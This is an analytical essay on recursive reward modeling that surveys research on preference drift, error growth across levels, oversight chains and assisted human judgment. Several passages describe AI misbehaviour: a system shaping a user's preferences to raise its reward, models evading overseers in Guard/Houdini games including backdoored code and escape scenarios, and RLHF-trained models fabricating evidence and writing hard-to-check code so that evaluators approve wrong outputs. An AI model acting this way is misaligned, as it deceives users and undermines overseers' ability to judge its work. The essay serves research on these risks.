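The philosophical version of the problem is how to define the reflection. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person, such as one with full information, would value. Measuring drift from reflective intent relies on a modest form of this view.

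Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its program. If you made Clippy far more intelligent, you could check that its values hadn't changed by reading the slot. People have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires that the idealization procedure is supposed to turn into coherent values. So nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it gives the right answer, because the answer is right only because the procedure produces it.

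This makes the choice of procedure very important, and requiring full information doesn't narrow it down enough. Carlsmith points out that a person might end up with different values depending on the order in which they learn facts, read books and have experiences, even if they eventually get through all of them. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn them into an egoist too. The novel might brainwash its readers or show them a more compelling way of life, and the altruist knows in advance which of these they would believe after reading it. An evaluation assistant's report on a novel raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale if it changes what the user admires without misinforming them.

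Letting the user choose the reflection procedure may not settle the target. People are in conflict about how to reflect as well as about what they want, and Carlsmith suspects that their choice could depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. He also considers letting the idealized person choose, so that a procedure passes if the person it produces approves of it. He finds this test too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing. A user who looks back over ten levels of assistance and is glad of every one has given the same sort of approval.

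A commenter on the essay suggested proceeding by "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next", and Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable process to defer to. The recursion is meant to work in much the same way. Small steps have an advantage over a single leap because the user can refuse a step that looks like brainwashing. But the same commenter expected the method to lose its value once the first few steps had fixed the most obvious problems, leaving hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. Even a seemingly simple step involves a value judgment, because different procedures can balance a person's conflicting desires differently.

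### A rule with two endpoints

Let *x* measure the user's taste in endings after some number of levels. At 1 the user firmly prefers tidy endings, at −1 the user firmly prefers ambiguous ones, and at 0 the user is undecided. Suppose that each level changes *x* to

*x* + 0.5*x*(1 − *x*²).

This hypothetical rule represents a user who leans slightly one way and an assistant that has learned from that lean, so its reports strengthen the lean. The change gets smaller as the user approaches a firm view. In the table, *x* starts at 0.05. The last column gives the gain at that point for a small new disturbance.

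| Levels completed | Taste (*x*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If *x* starts at −0.05 instead, every value of *x* has the opposite sign and the user ends up with a firm preference for ambiguous novels. An initial difference of 0.1, on a scale two units wide, decides the outcome, and that difference might come from which novel the user happened to judge first.

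A developer who measured the gain at the ninth level would find that 95% of any small disturbance disappears by the next level. This is excellent self-correction in a sense, but it preserves a taste that the early levels selected more or less by accident. The outcome also becomes harder to change. At the start, a push of just over 0.05 in the other direction sends the user to the opposite endpoint. After five levels it takes more than 0.37, and after nine about 0.98.

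The recursion here has two fixed points, and neither is more accurate than the other unless the user had a reflective intent to begin with. A recursion that settles on a single wrong target instead makes the same mistake from every starting point, and a developer who knew the user's intent could subtract it. We can't tell from the rule alone whether the user had a reflective intent. A recursion could have two endpoints even if the user would definitely prefer ambiguous novels after careful reflection without an assistant. One endpoint would then be right and the other would be target drift. Two endpoints are evidence against a determinate target only if both paths were acceptable ways to reflect.

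Mixing in judgments that the user makes alone would slow the process down. If these judgments are undecided, at 0, and have weight α, the gain at 0 falls from 1.5 to 1.5(1 − α). With α at 0.2, there are still two endpoints, at about 0.71 and −0.71. With α above one third, the gain is below one and the user stays undecided however many levels there are. That may well be the most faithful outcome, but it gives the novelist agent no guidance about endings.

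### Rewards that an AI can influence

In the rule above, the lean grows out of habit, without anything trying to influence the user. An agent trained for reward may get more of it by influencing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this by modifying the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which one fixed reward function scores every action. In the modified model, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ.

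"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In its main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him any, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once he is one, he wants the system always to show him such content, even if he were to stop believing it. Neither policy is best according to both of Bob's reward functions, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

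Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings of each action at the time it happens. The natural Bob rates the first exposure −100, and the influenced Bob rates every later one 100. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Most readers will feel that the natural Bob is the one to listen to, a feeling that Carroll and colleagues attribute to the story rather than the structure of the problem. If the system instead offered Bob lessons in a kind of music he dislikes at first and later loves, the numbers could stay the same, but the influence might seem like a benefit.

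Retraining the reward model on Bob's latest preferences doesn't settle the question either. Carroll and colleagues note that once he is in the influenced state, he may just ask to stay there. Recursive reward modeling faces the same difficulty because it involves asking the user again at every level.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI might pursue when preferences can change, and none works in every case. Scoring everything by the person's final view is the closest to ordinary training on human feedback, in which people compare outputs after seeing them, but it gives the AI an incentive to influence Bob even over a single step. Using the person's initial view avoids some of this, but it can lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown, and it can make people miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but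 would hate the life, and an AI that serves his initial ambition gets him to become one and keeps him at it. An AI could instead use the preferences that the person would have developed without it, but it then wouldn't help them improve on those. Developers could also pick one reward function as the correct one. Reflective intent would be a good choice if it existed, but if it doesn't, someone has to choose on other grounds.

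Their most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In recursive reward modeling, this would mean using an assistant only where the user would approve both before and after being influenced by it. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, since his two versions disagree about everything else. A user's possible selves probably agree on much more than Bob's do. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, which is that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. Their examples are small and designed to show that each objective can fail, so we can't infer from them how often it would.

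### How many tasks have no determinate answer

Most instructions make modest demands, such as that a summary match the book or that a program run. A user who asks for a novel may have no settled view about the ending, but does have settled views about spelling, consistency and whether a chapter makes sense. They will also reject a novel that copies its best pages from another author, however much they reflect. On all these points, drift has a definite size that the user can in principle discover.

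A task can also be hard to judge and still have a definite target. A proof may be far too long for the user to check, but it is still either valid or invalid, and no assistant can change that. Recursive reward modeling was designed for work that is hard to judge, and much of that work may be like the proof. Indeterminacy is a bigger problem for open-ended jobs such as running a company, where part of the task is deciding what counts as doing it well.

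Even open-ended tasks have some wrong answers. Carlsmith observes that hardly any of a person's possible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if those selves disagree about a lot else. He thinks the right response to the remaining disagreement may be tolerance. One of the replies to Dai made the same point about AI: if the endpoints of reflection differ slightly but are all acceptable, it may not matter much which one we reach. This is persuasive for the endings of novels, but less so if two endpoints are very different and each looks terrible to someone who reached the other, or if the assistant's developer profits from one of them.

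The objection limits what we can expect from recursive reward modeling on some tasks, and perhaps on some parts of most tasks, but it doesn't refute the method in general. Dai's partial utility function describes this situation quite well. Where the user has definite views, the recursion has a target and can succeed or fail at reaching it. The danger is that users may not notice when the work has moved beyond those views, because an assistant can help them reach a confident verdict whether or not they have definite views.

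### Running the recursion twice

A direct test would run the whole recursion twice for one user, with the same tasks and number of levels but two different sets of assistants, both of which the user would have accepted as fair beforehand. The user would then judge the same 100 pairs of novels with the final assistant from each run, and the experimenters would compare the two sets of verdicts.

People are inconsistent, so the experimenters also need to know how often the verdicts would differ if the assistants were the same both times. Suppose two such runs agree on 90 of 100 pairs, and two runs with different assistants agree on 70. The choice of assistants then accounts for roughly 20 of the 30 disagreements.

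The user would next see both sets of verdicts, with the reasons for each, and say which they accept, though they might reject both. If they reject one set because, for example, its assistant never mentioned some copied pages, then there was a definite answer and that run drifted from it. If they accept both as reasonable, the user has a range of acceptable standards for those pairs and no single target within it, so developers could let the agent write either kind of novel.

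The result would be hardest to interpret if the user always sided with the assistant they used last. The user may never have had a determinate preference, or each assistant in turn may have overridden it. The judgments the user made before using either assistant would help distinguish these cases. If those judgments were firm and consistent on the same pairs, an assistant probably overrode them, though it may have done so by teaching the user something. If they were split almost evenly, a missing preference is more likely. The final comparison also has to be simple enough for the user to make alone, since otherwise a third assistant could decide it.

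A real user can't begin the second run without remembering the first. A commenter on Dai's 2022 post similarly argued that the convergence of moral reflection is hard to study in a single person without the technology to copy them. The commenter suggested surveying people before and after retreats devoted to reflection, to see whether their starting views predict their final ones. To study the recursion, experimenters could recruit many users, pair those with similar unassisted judgments, and randomly assign the members of each pair to different assistants. No user would experience both outcomes, but each could still review their partner's verdicts. The experimenters should also compare users who had the same assistants, because under a rule like the one in the table, two nearly identical people could reach opposite endpoints with identical help.

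Agreement between the runs would suggest a stable target only if the assistants were really different. Two assistants built from the same underlying model may both favor tidy plots, and would then lead the user to the same result whether or not the user had intended it.

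## Do errors grow or shrink from one level to the next?

No published experiment seems to have measured the gain in a recursion where a person judges every level with the previous agent's help. Researchers have instead studied parts of the process: reward models that retrain on new judgments, chains of AI overseers, critiques of critiques, and models that learn from their predecessors' output. Errors shrink in some of these experiments and grow in others, depending largely on what one round passes to the next and whether the standard of judgment comes from outside the loop.

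### Retraining the reward model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested over four rounds whether fresh judgments stop an agent from exploiting flaws in its reward model. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair, in place of human labelers. A second reward model, a hundredth the size of the first, learned to predict those choices, and the language model then trained on the smaller model's scores.

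The gap between the small model's scores and the large model's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the language model eventually changed so much that the large model's score for its answers fell below zero. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even after equally large changes, at least when the language model started each round afresh. The improvement slowed after the third round, and Wolf and colleagues still found a small gap after the fourth in every design they tried.

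They also found that pooling the judgments from all rounds led to better answers, as measured by the large model, than using only the latest batch. But by the final round the pooled data set was four times as large. When they sampled from all the rounds and kept the training set at its original size, the result was only slightly better than with the latest batch alone. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from having more judgments.

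Errors can also persist in the language model, even after the reward model improves. The most robust method restarted from the same initial model in every round. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the model exploited its reward again in the second round, and its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A third method, which blended the old and new weights, improved steadily, but its worst runs did not recover.

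This experiment can't detect target drift, because the judge never changes and never gets help. It shows only that a learned reward can catch up with a fixed standard. Wolf and colleagues also note that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the agent that trains on it. That generally violates the sensitivity condition under which retraining is sure to converge, so the narrowing they observed over four rounds is not guaranteed to continue.

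### Chains of overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of oversight would succeed if each trusted AI system checked a stronger one, which then became the next checker. It models each check as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. Fourteen language models took part, though not every model played every game. The last column gives the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points stronger than the first Guard in general ability.

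| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, with a third model as narrator | 9.4% |

The points are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns differences in skill into chances of winning. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

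1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

In each game, each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues measure general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. They fit a line to show how skill at each game rises with general ability.

A chain of *n* steps divides the gap in general ability into *n* equal parts. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier to win but gives the chain more places to fail. The next table applies this formula to three hypothetical games in which skill rises point for point with general ability. In the first two, a Houdini is 400 points weaker at the game than a Guard of the same general ability. In the third, the two are equally skilled.

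| Steps | Gap of 400, Guards favored | Gap of 800, Guards favored | Gap of 400, evenly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% | 2% |
| 6 | 44% | 31% | under 1% |

When the game favors Guards, the best number of steps rises with the gap, here from two to four. Otherwise a single step is best, because extra steps only multiply poor odds. In three of the four real games (Mafia, Debate and Wargames), Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do, and the best number of steps also rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gain more, and the best number of steps is two for a middling gap and one for a large gap.

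The percentages are rough. The fourteen models span only 274 points of general ability, so a gap of 400 requires extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The debate figure looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that could "compound or attenuate errors". The gain measures the size of that dependence.

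In this model, an overseer that passes its check becomes fully trusted, so a Houdini with a slight preference for tidy plots would count as a complete success. The estimates therefore concern sudden failures, where one bad step ruins the chain, and are of little use for judging small distortions. They are relevant to choosing the number of levels, which the 2018 proposal does not specify. A developer who wanted each step to be small might choose too many levels.

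### Judging a critique instead of the work

A long chain is more promising if the judge's job gets easier at each level. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees, most of them full-time data annotators. One group answered multiple-choice questions. A second group saw two of those answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group saw the two answers and two critiques, and on two of the tests a fourth group also saw two critiques of the critiques. Each test had 64 questions.

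| What the evaluator sees | English reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Two answers as well | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Two critiques as well | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Two critiques of critiques as well | 67.2% | 93.8% |

People became more accurate and more confident at each stage, without taking longer overall. Some of the gain comes from using more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared the last row with a majority vote among three evaluators from the row above, which takes similar effort. The vote scored 63.0% in English and 91.1% in mathematics, so the extra layer improved the result by only two or three questions out of 64.

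The results are less clear when an AI supplies the answers and critiques. Wen and colleagues tested two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on harder mathematics and English questions. People working alone answered 44% of the mathematics questions and 34% of the English questions correctly. Seeing the AI's answers and critiques raised their accuracy to between 56% and 70%. Adding the AI's critiques of its critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of test and model and raised it in the fourth. With so few questions, these changes may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that accuracy improves steadily with each level of critique.

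The most relevant figures for inherited error come from a version without people, in which Wen and colleagues had AI models critique their own answers to questions they got right some of the time but less than 70% of the time. When both answers under review were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer in only 1.1% of cases. The rate was 1.6% one layer up and 1.3% two layers up. For Gemma2 9B, it was 13.6% at the first layer, then 4.8% and 2.7%. A mistake that both inputs shared was therefore rarely corrected. When one input was right and the other wrong, Qwen chose correctly little more than half the time. Both are small models by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may catch more errors.

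In this study, nobody trains on anyone else's verdict, so an error spreads only if the next reader believes it. In recursive reward modeling, the next agent can also learn the error in training. The critics in the study can always check the question and the original answers, which the user of a long recursion may not have time to do.

### Models that train their successors

OpenAI's 2021 book summarizer combined training with human judgment at several levels, but we can't tell from its labelers' ratings which mistakes a level introduced and which it inherited from earlier levels. Two later lines of work removed the human evaluators from the chain.

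*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Collin Burns and colleagues, 2023) introduced weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels data and a stronger model learns from the labels. In the chained version, the stronger model then labels data for a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues note that the students sometimes outperform the labels they learned from. Some errors therefore shrink from one level to the next (a gain below one), though probably not all do. A student may drop mistakes that follow no pattern, because it can't learn them, but a capable student can learn a consistent bias well, such as a preference for tidy plots.

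In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model score its own answers and train on the scores over several rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simple form of this loop, in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the current model assigns it. Each round makes likely answers likelier. Suppose a model gives novels tidy endings 55% of the time, and each round raises the odds of a tidy ending to the power of 1.5. The share of tidy endings reaches 82% after five rounds and 97% after seven. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but reinforces the mistake if it isn't.

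In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring a gain. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They gave each language model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. They had a model with the trait generate text, trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated the cycle. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

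Most traits held steady or faded. With enough data in each cycle, a gushing, mystical style lasted for at least 20 cycles without getting stronger, a gain of about one. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its starting strength in the fourth cycle or later. This happened 12 times in 270 runs that trained models on free-form documents. Small differences in the starting data could affect whether a trait grew. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of it, but with 26 examples it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Earlier, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that political bias grew across cycles in GPT-2, a much older model.

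The results changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Traits often grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, but they mostly didn't when each cycle restarted from the original model. Wolf and colleagues' agents likewise failed to recover when they kept their weights between rounds. Both results suggest that developers should retrain each agent from a clean starting point, even though this also discards useful learning.

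Some of the growth comes from the design, in which the preferred answer always came from the newest model. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who keep preferring recent outputs, but they acknowledge that real users may stop liking a trait once it becomes extreme. A person in the loop could also make things worse by rewarding a trait that imitation alone would only have preserved.

Amplifying a trait usually made the text less coherent. Superstitious optimism ended in strings of lucky emojis, and other runs produced increasingly short and repetitive sentences. Roe and colleagues call this tradeoff a natural deterrent, because developers would notice the incoherence. It protects less against a bias that leaves the text coherent. For example, a novelist agent could resolve every plotline and still write good sentences.

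### Replacing or keeping the old data

Whether errors keep growing also depends on whether earlier data is kept. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied model collapse, the progressive decline of models that train on their predecessors' output. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, used each model to write a new data set of the same size, and trained a new model from scratch. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the old ones.

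Larger data sets don't fully explain this. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with a growing number of new ones, to match the size of the accumulated data, the models still got worse, but more slowly. Accumulating data also worked over eight generations of models that predict the shapes of molecules. It worked less well for models that generate faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

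A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose each generation estimates a quantity *w* from the data, then produces new data centered on its estimate, and generation *i* adds an error *eᵢ*. If new data replace old data, the *n*th estimate is

*w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₙ*.

If all batches stay in the data, the newest is only one *n*th of the total and moves the estimate by only *eₙ*/*n*, so the *n*th estimate is

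*w* + *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + … + *eₙ*/*n*.

When errors are random and independent, their average squares add up. With replacement, the average squared error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first. With accumulation, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times that of the first, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645 (*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, 2024). If the data sets grow but are entirely new each time, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows roughly as the logarithm of *n*.

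The limit depends on the errors being random. If every generation errs by the same amount *b* in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and with accumulation they total *b*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), which grows without limit as *n* increases. The table uses the fresh error of 0.02 from earlier examples.

| Error added by each generation | Replaced, after 10 | Replaced, after 100 | Kept, after 10 | Kept, after 100 |
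|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, typical size 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Always 0.02 in one direction | 0.200 | 2.000 | 0.059 | 0.104 |

Keeping the old data stops random error from growing but only slows the growth of a consistent bias. That may be enough in practice, since the bias would take over 12,000 generations to reach 0.20. But this assumes that the old data remain relevant, and in recursive reward modeling the tasks change from level to level. Keeping old data should work best where successive levels judge similar work.

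*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. This appears to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but much of the dispute is over what counts as collapse, as *Position* (2025) explains in a comparison of the definitions. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed and compares a model trained on the mixture with one trained on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. A model's error can stop growing and still remain higher than it would have been with only real data, much as a distortion with a gain below one settles above zero.

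Several studies from 2026 examine what properties the added data need. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) followed image generators for eight generations, with fresh data making up between 10% and 90% of the training set. It proves that the models stay within δ/(1 − κ) of a limiting distribution, where δ is the error of one generation and κ corresponds to the gain. This bound has the same form as *b*/(1 − λ), but it applies to the distance from the limiting distribution rather than from the real images.

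*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares retraining to inheritance in a small population, where rare traits vanish by chance, and verified real data to immigrants. In this model, the number of real examples each generation receives matters, not their share of the data. By analogy, 200 unassisted judgments per level might preserve a rare preference equally well among 2,000 assisted judgments or 200,000. This applies only to chance losses. If the assisted judgments are consistently biased, the share does matter, because 200 unassisted judgments can't shift the average of 200,000 assisted ones much.

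The fresh data also have to be unbiased. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves that if the data come from a fixed biased source, training converges to the biased distribution as fast as it would have converged to the true one. New human judgments that share an assistant's bias would be such a source.

A random error can become consistent if each generation repeats it. In *Break Step* (2026), a language model trained on 2,100 of its own continuations in each of three generations. When the software reused the same random numbers every time, seven of the eight starting models quickly lost diversity. With new random numbers, all seven kept it, although five of the eight models still drifted slowly. Similarly, if recursive reward modeling used the same few novels for evaluation at every level, the chance selection of those novels could create a lasting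 preference.

### Planting a known bias

Experimenters could measure the gain directly by planting a bias in the first assistant. They would train two versions of A₁, identical except that one describes tidy plots a little too favorably. Each version would start its own chain, with the same tasks, training methods and number of levels, and with users who make similar judgments without help. At every level, users in both chains would judge the same fixed set of novels with help from their chain's latest assistant.

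Suppose users with the slanted A₁ give tidy plots 0.10 more than users in the other chain, and the difference two levels later is 0.04. The two chains should add the same fresh error on average, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves what remains of the planted bias. If the gain is the same at both steps, then

λ² = 0.04/0.10, so λ = √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

With a fresh error of 0.02 per level and a gain of 0.63, the distortion would settle at about 0.05. The experimenters can measure the gain on novels, where nobody knows how much credit a tidy plot deserves, because the comparison uses only the difference between chains. To measure the fresh error, they would need tasks with known answers.

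They should also measure the difference at the level in between. If each step multiplies the bias by 0.63, the difference there should be about 0.06. If they found 0.02, the bias would have shrunk from 0.10 to 0.02 and then doubled to 0.04, which can't be seen from the average gain alone. Planting biases of 0.05 and 0.20 as well would show whether small biases grow while large ones shrink, which could happen if users object only to bias they can see.

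One pair of chains wouldn't be enough. If the final difference of 0.04 has a margin of error of 0.04 either way, the gain could be anything from 0 to 0.89, even ignoring the uncertainty in the starting bias. Halving the margin takes about four times as many chains. Collecting more judgments within a chain helps less, because everyone in it relies on the same trained assistants. Roe and colleagues' results show that a lot can depend on small chance differences in training.

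Another pair of chains could replace the users with an AI judge that always accepts the assistant's recommendation. If the gain were 0.95 with that judge and 0.63 with people, the users would be removing about a third of the bias that would otherwise pass to the next level. Other pairs could pool the judgments from all levels or carry over the agents' weights, to test whether the results from Wolf, Gerstgrasser, Roe and their colleagues hold when a person judges with an assistant's help.

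The experimenters would have to plant omissions separately. Users can disagree with a slanted description of a plot, especially if they read a few chapters themselves. But if an assistant never mentions copied passages, nothing in its answers prompts users to look for them, so the gain for this omission could be close to one even if the bias toward tidy plots fades quickly.

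## Do assistants push human judgment in one direction unnoticed?

Over many levels, a consistent bias does far more harm than random errors, which partly cancel. A second assistant with the same bias won't flag it. Most studies of assisted judgment report accuracy, which can improve while the bias gets worse.

Suppose a user compares 1,000 pairs of novels, each with one tidy and one ambiguous plot, and experimenters know which novel is better. Alone, the user gets 200 pairs wrong, and half of those mistakes favor the tidy novel. With an assistant, the user gets 150 wrong, but 130 of those mistakes favor the tidy novel and 20 favor the ambiguous one. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the user now picks the tidy novel in 110 more pairs than they should. An agent trained on these verdicts gets more accurate labels overall, but those labels also steadily push it toward tidy plots.

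### Flaws found and flaws invented

Early experiments with AI critics found a shift in one direction, toward harsher ratings. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues gave labelers model-written critiques of the answers they were judging. The labelers found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, and they gave the answers lower ratings. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and the most common complaint was that something was missing.

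Lower ratings are an improvement if the flaws behind them matter to the reader. But a critic may detect a missing detail more easily than a misleading emphasis, and the next agent would then learn to include too many details. The labelers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. The critic had also learned from the same pool of labelers, so it probably missed some of the same flaws they did.

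Critics can also report flaws that don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics at OpenAI to review code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and evaluators preferred their critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they invented some bugs, which could lead a reviewer into a mistake they wouldn't have made alone. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In its summary of the work, OpenAI also reports that a second reviewer preferred a human-AI team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. That is weaker evidence than a count of real bugs, because the second reviewer might also take an invented bug as a sign of a thorough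 review.

Recurring false alarms are the bigger problem. If a critic keeps flagging an unusual but correct way of writing a loop, reviewers may mark it down every time, and the next coding agent will avoid it.

### Following an assistant that is wrong

The main danger for the recursion is that people accept an assistant's errors along with its correct answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which few participants knew anything about. All participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

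In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions and then discussed them with an older OpenAI model. The model's initial answer was right for three of the four. The discussion raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's initial answers.

People had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A discussion typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's initial answer by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was initially wrong, but in 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the discussion and argued for it. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions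 won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

In the second study, people had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right three-quarters of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. After the research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus per correct answer, offered to about a third of them, didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any claim GPT-4 had made along the way. If so, people can check a wrong answer at length and still believe it because many of its statements are true.

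That comes close to directly demonstrating an unnoticed shift, since people who sensed they were being misled would have become less confident. Having GPT-4 suggest ways to test its own answer didn't fix the problem either. The half of participants who also received its list of research questions scored 73%, against 74% for the rest.

Ten more people did the research without any AI, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, against 4 to 6 points in the assisted groups. Two of the ten beat all 106 assisted participants, and two did worse than nearly all of them. A group of ten is too small to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if the assisted participants were mostly repeating GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes.

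More capable assistants may influence human judgment more. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which an AI adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. A real assistant is wrong less often, so following it reduces accuracy less on average, but the remaining errors end up in the next agent's training data.

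### Approval that rises without correctness

Recursive reward modeling trains agents on a prediction of what the user will approve, whereas the model in Recchia and colleagues' second study had not been trained to win the approval of those particular freelancers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on predicted approval affected people's judgment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

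The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of answers to similar questions and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests available, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. None of these evaluators knew whether the output came from before or after the training.

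| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

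The models' actual correctness barely changed. Each question had two possible answers, and the evaluators in the first row ended up less accurate than random guessing.

After training, the reading model fabricated evidence more convincingly, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. Its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, including tests that had played no part in the training. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

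These evaluators worked under tight time limits and had no assistant. An assistant is meant to expose fabricated evidence, and might have done so here. But in recursive reward modeling, the trained agent becomes the next assistant, and it could defend a wrong assessment of someone else's work just as persuasively.

The damage came from flaws in the reward. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Developers can do this for code with thorough tests, but recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks that have no such reward. An automatic detector that examines a model's internal activations did little better than chance on the models trained on the flawed reward, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

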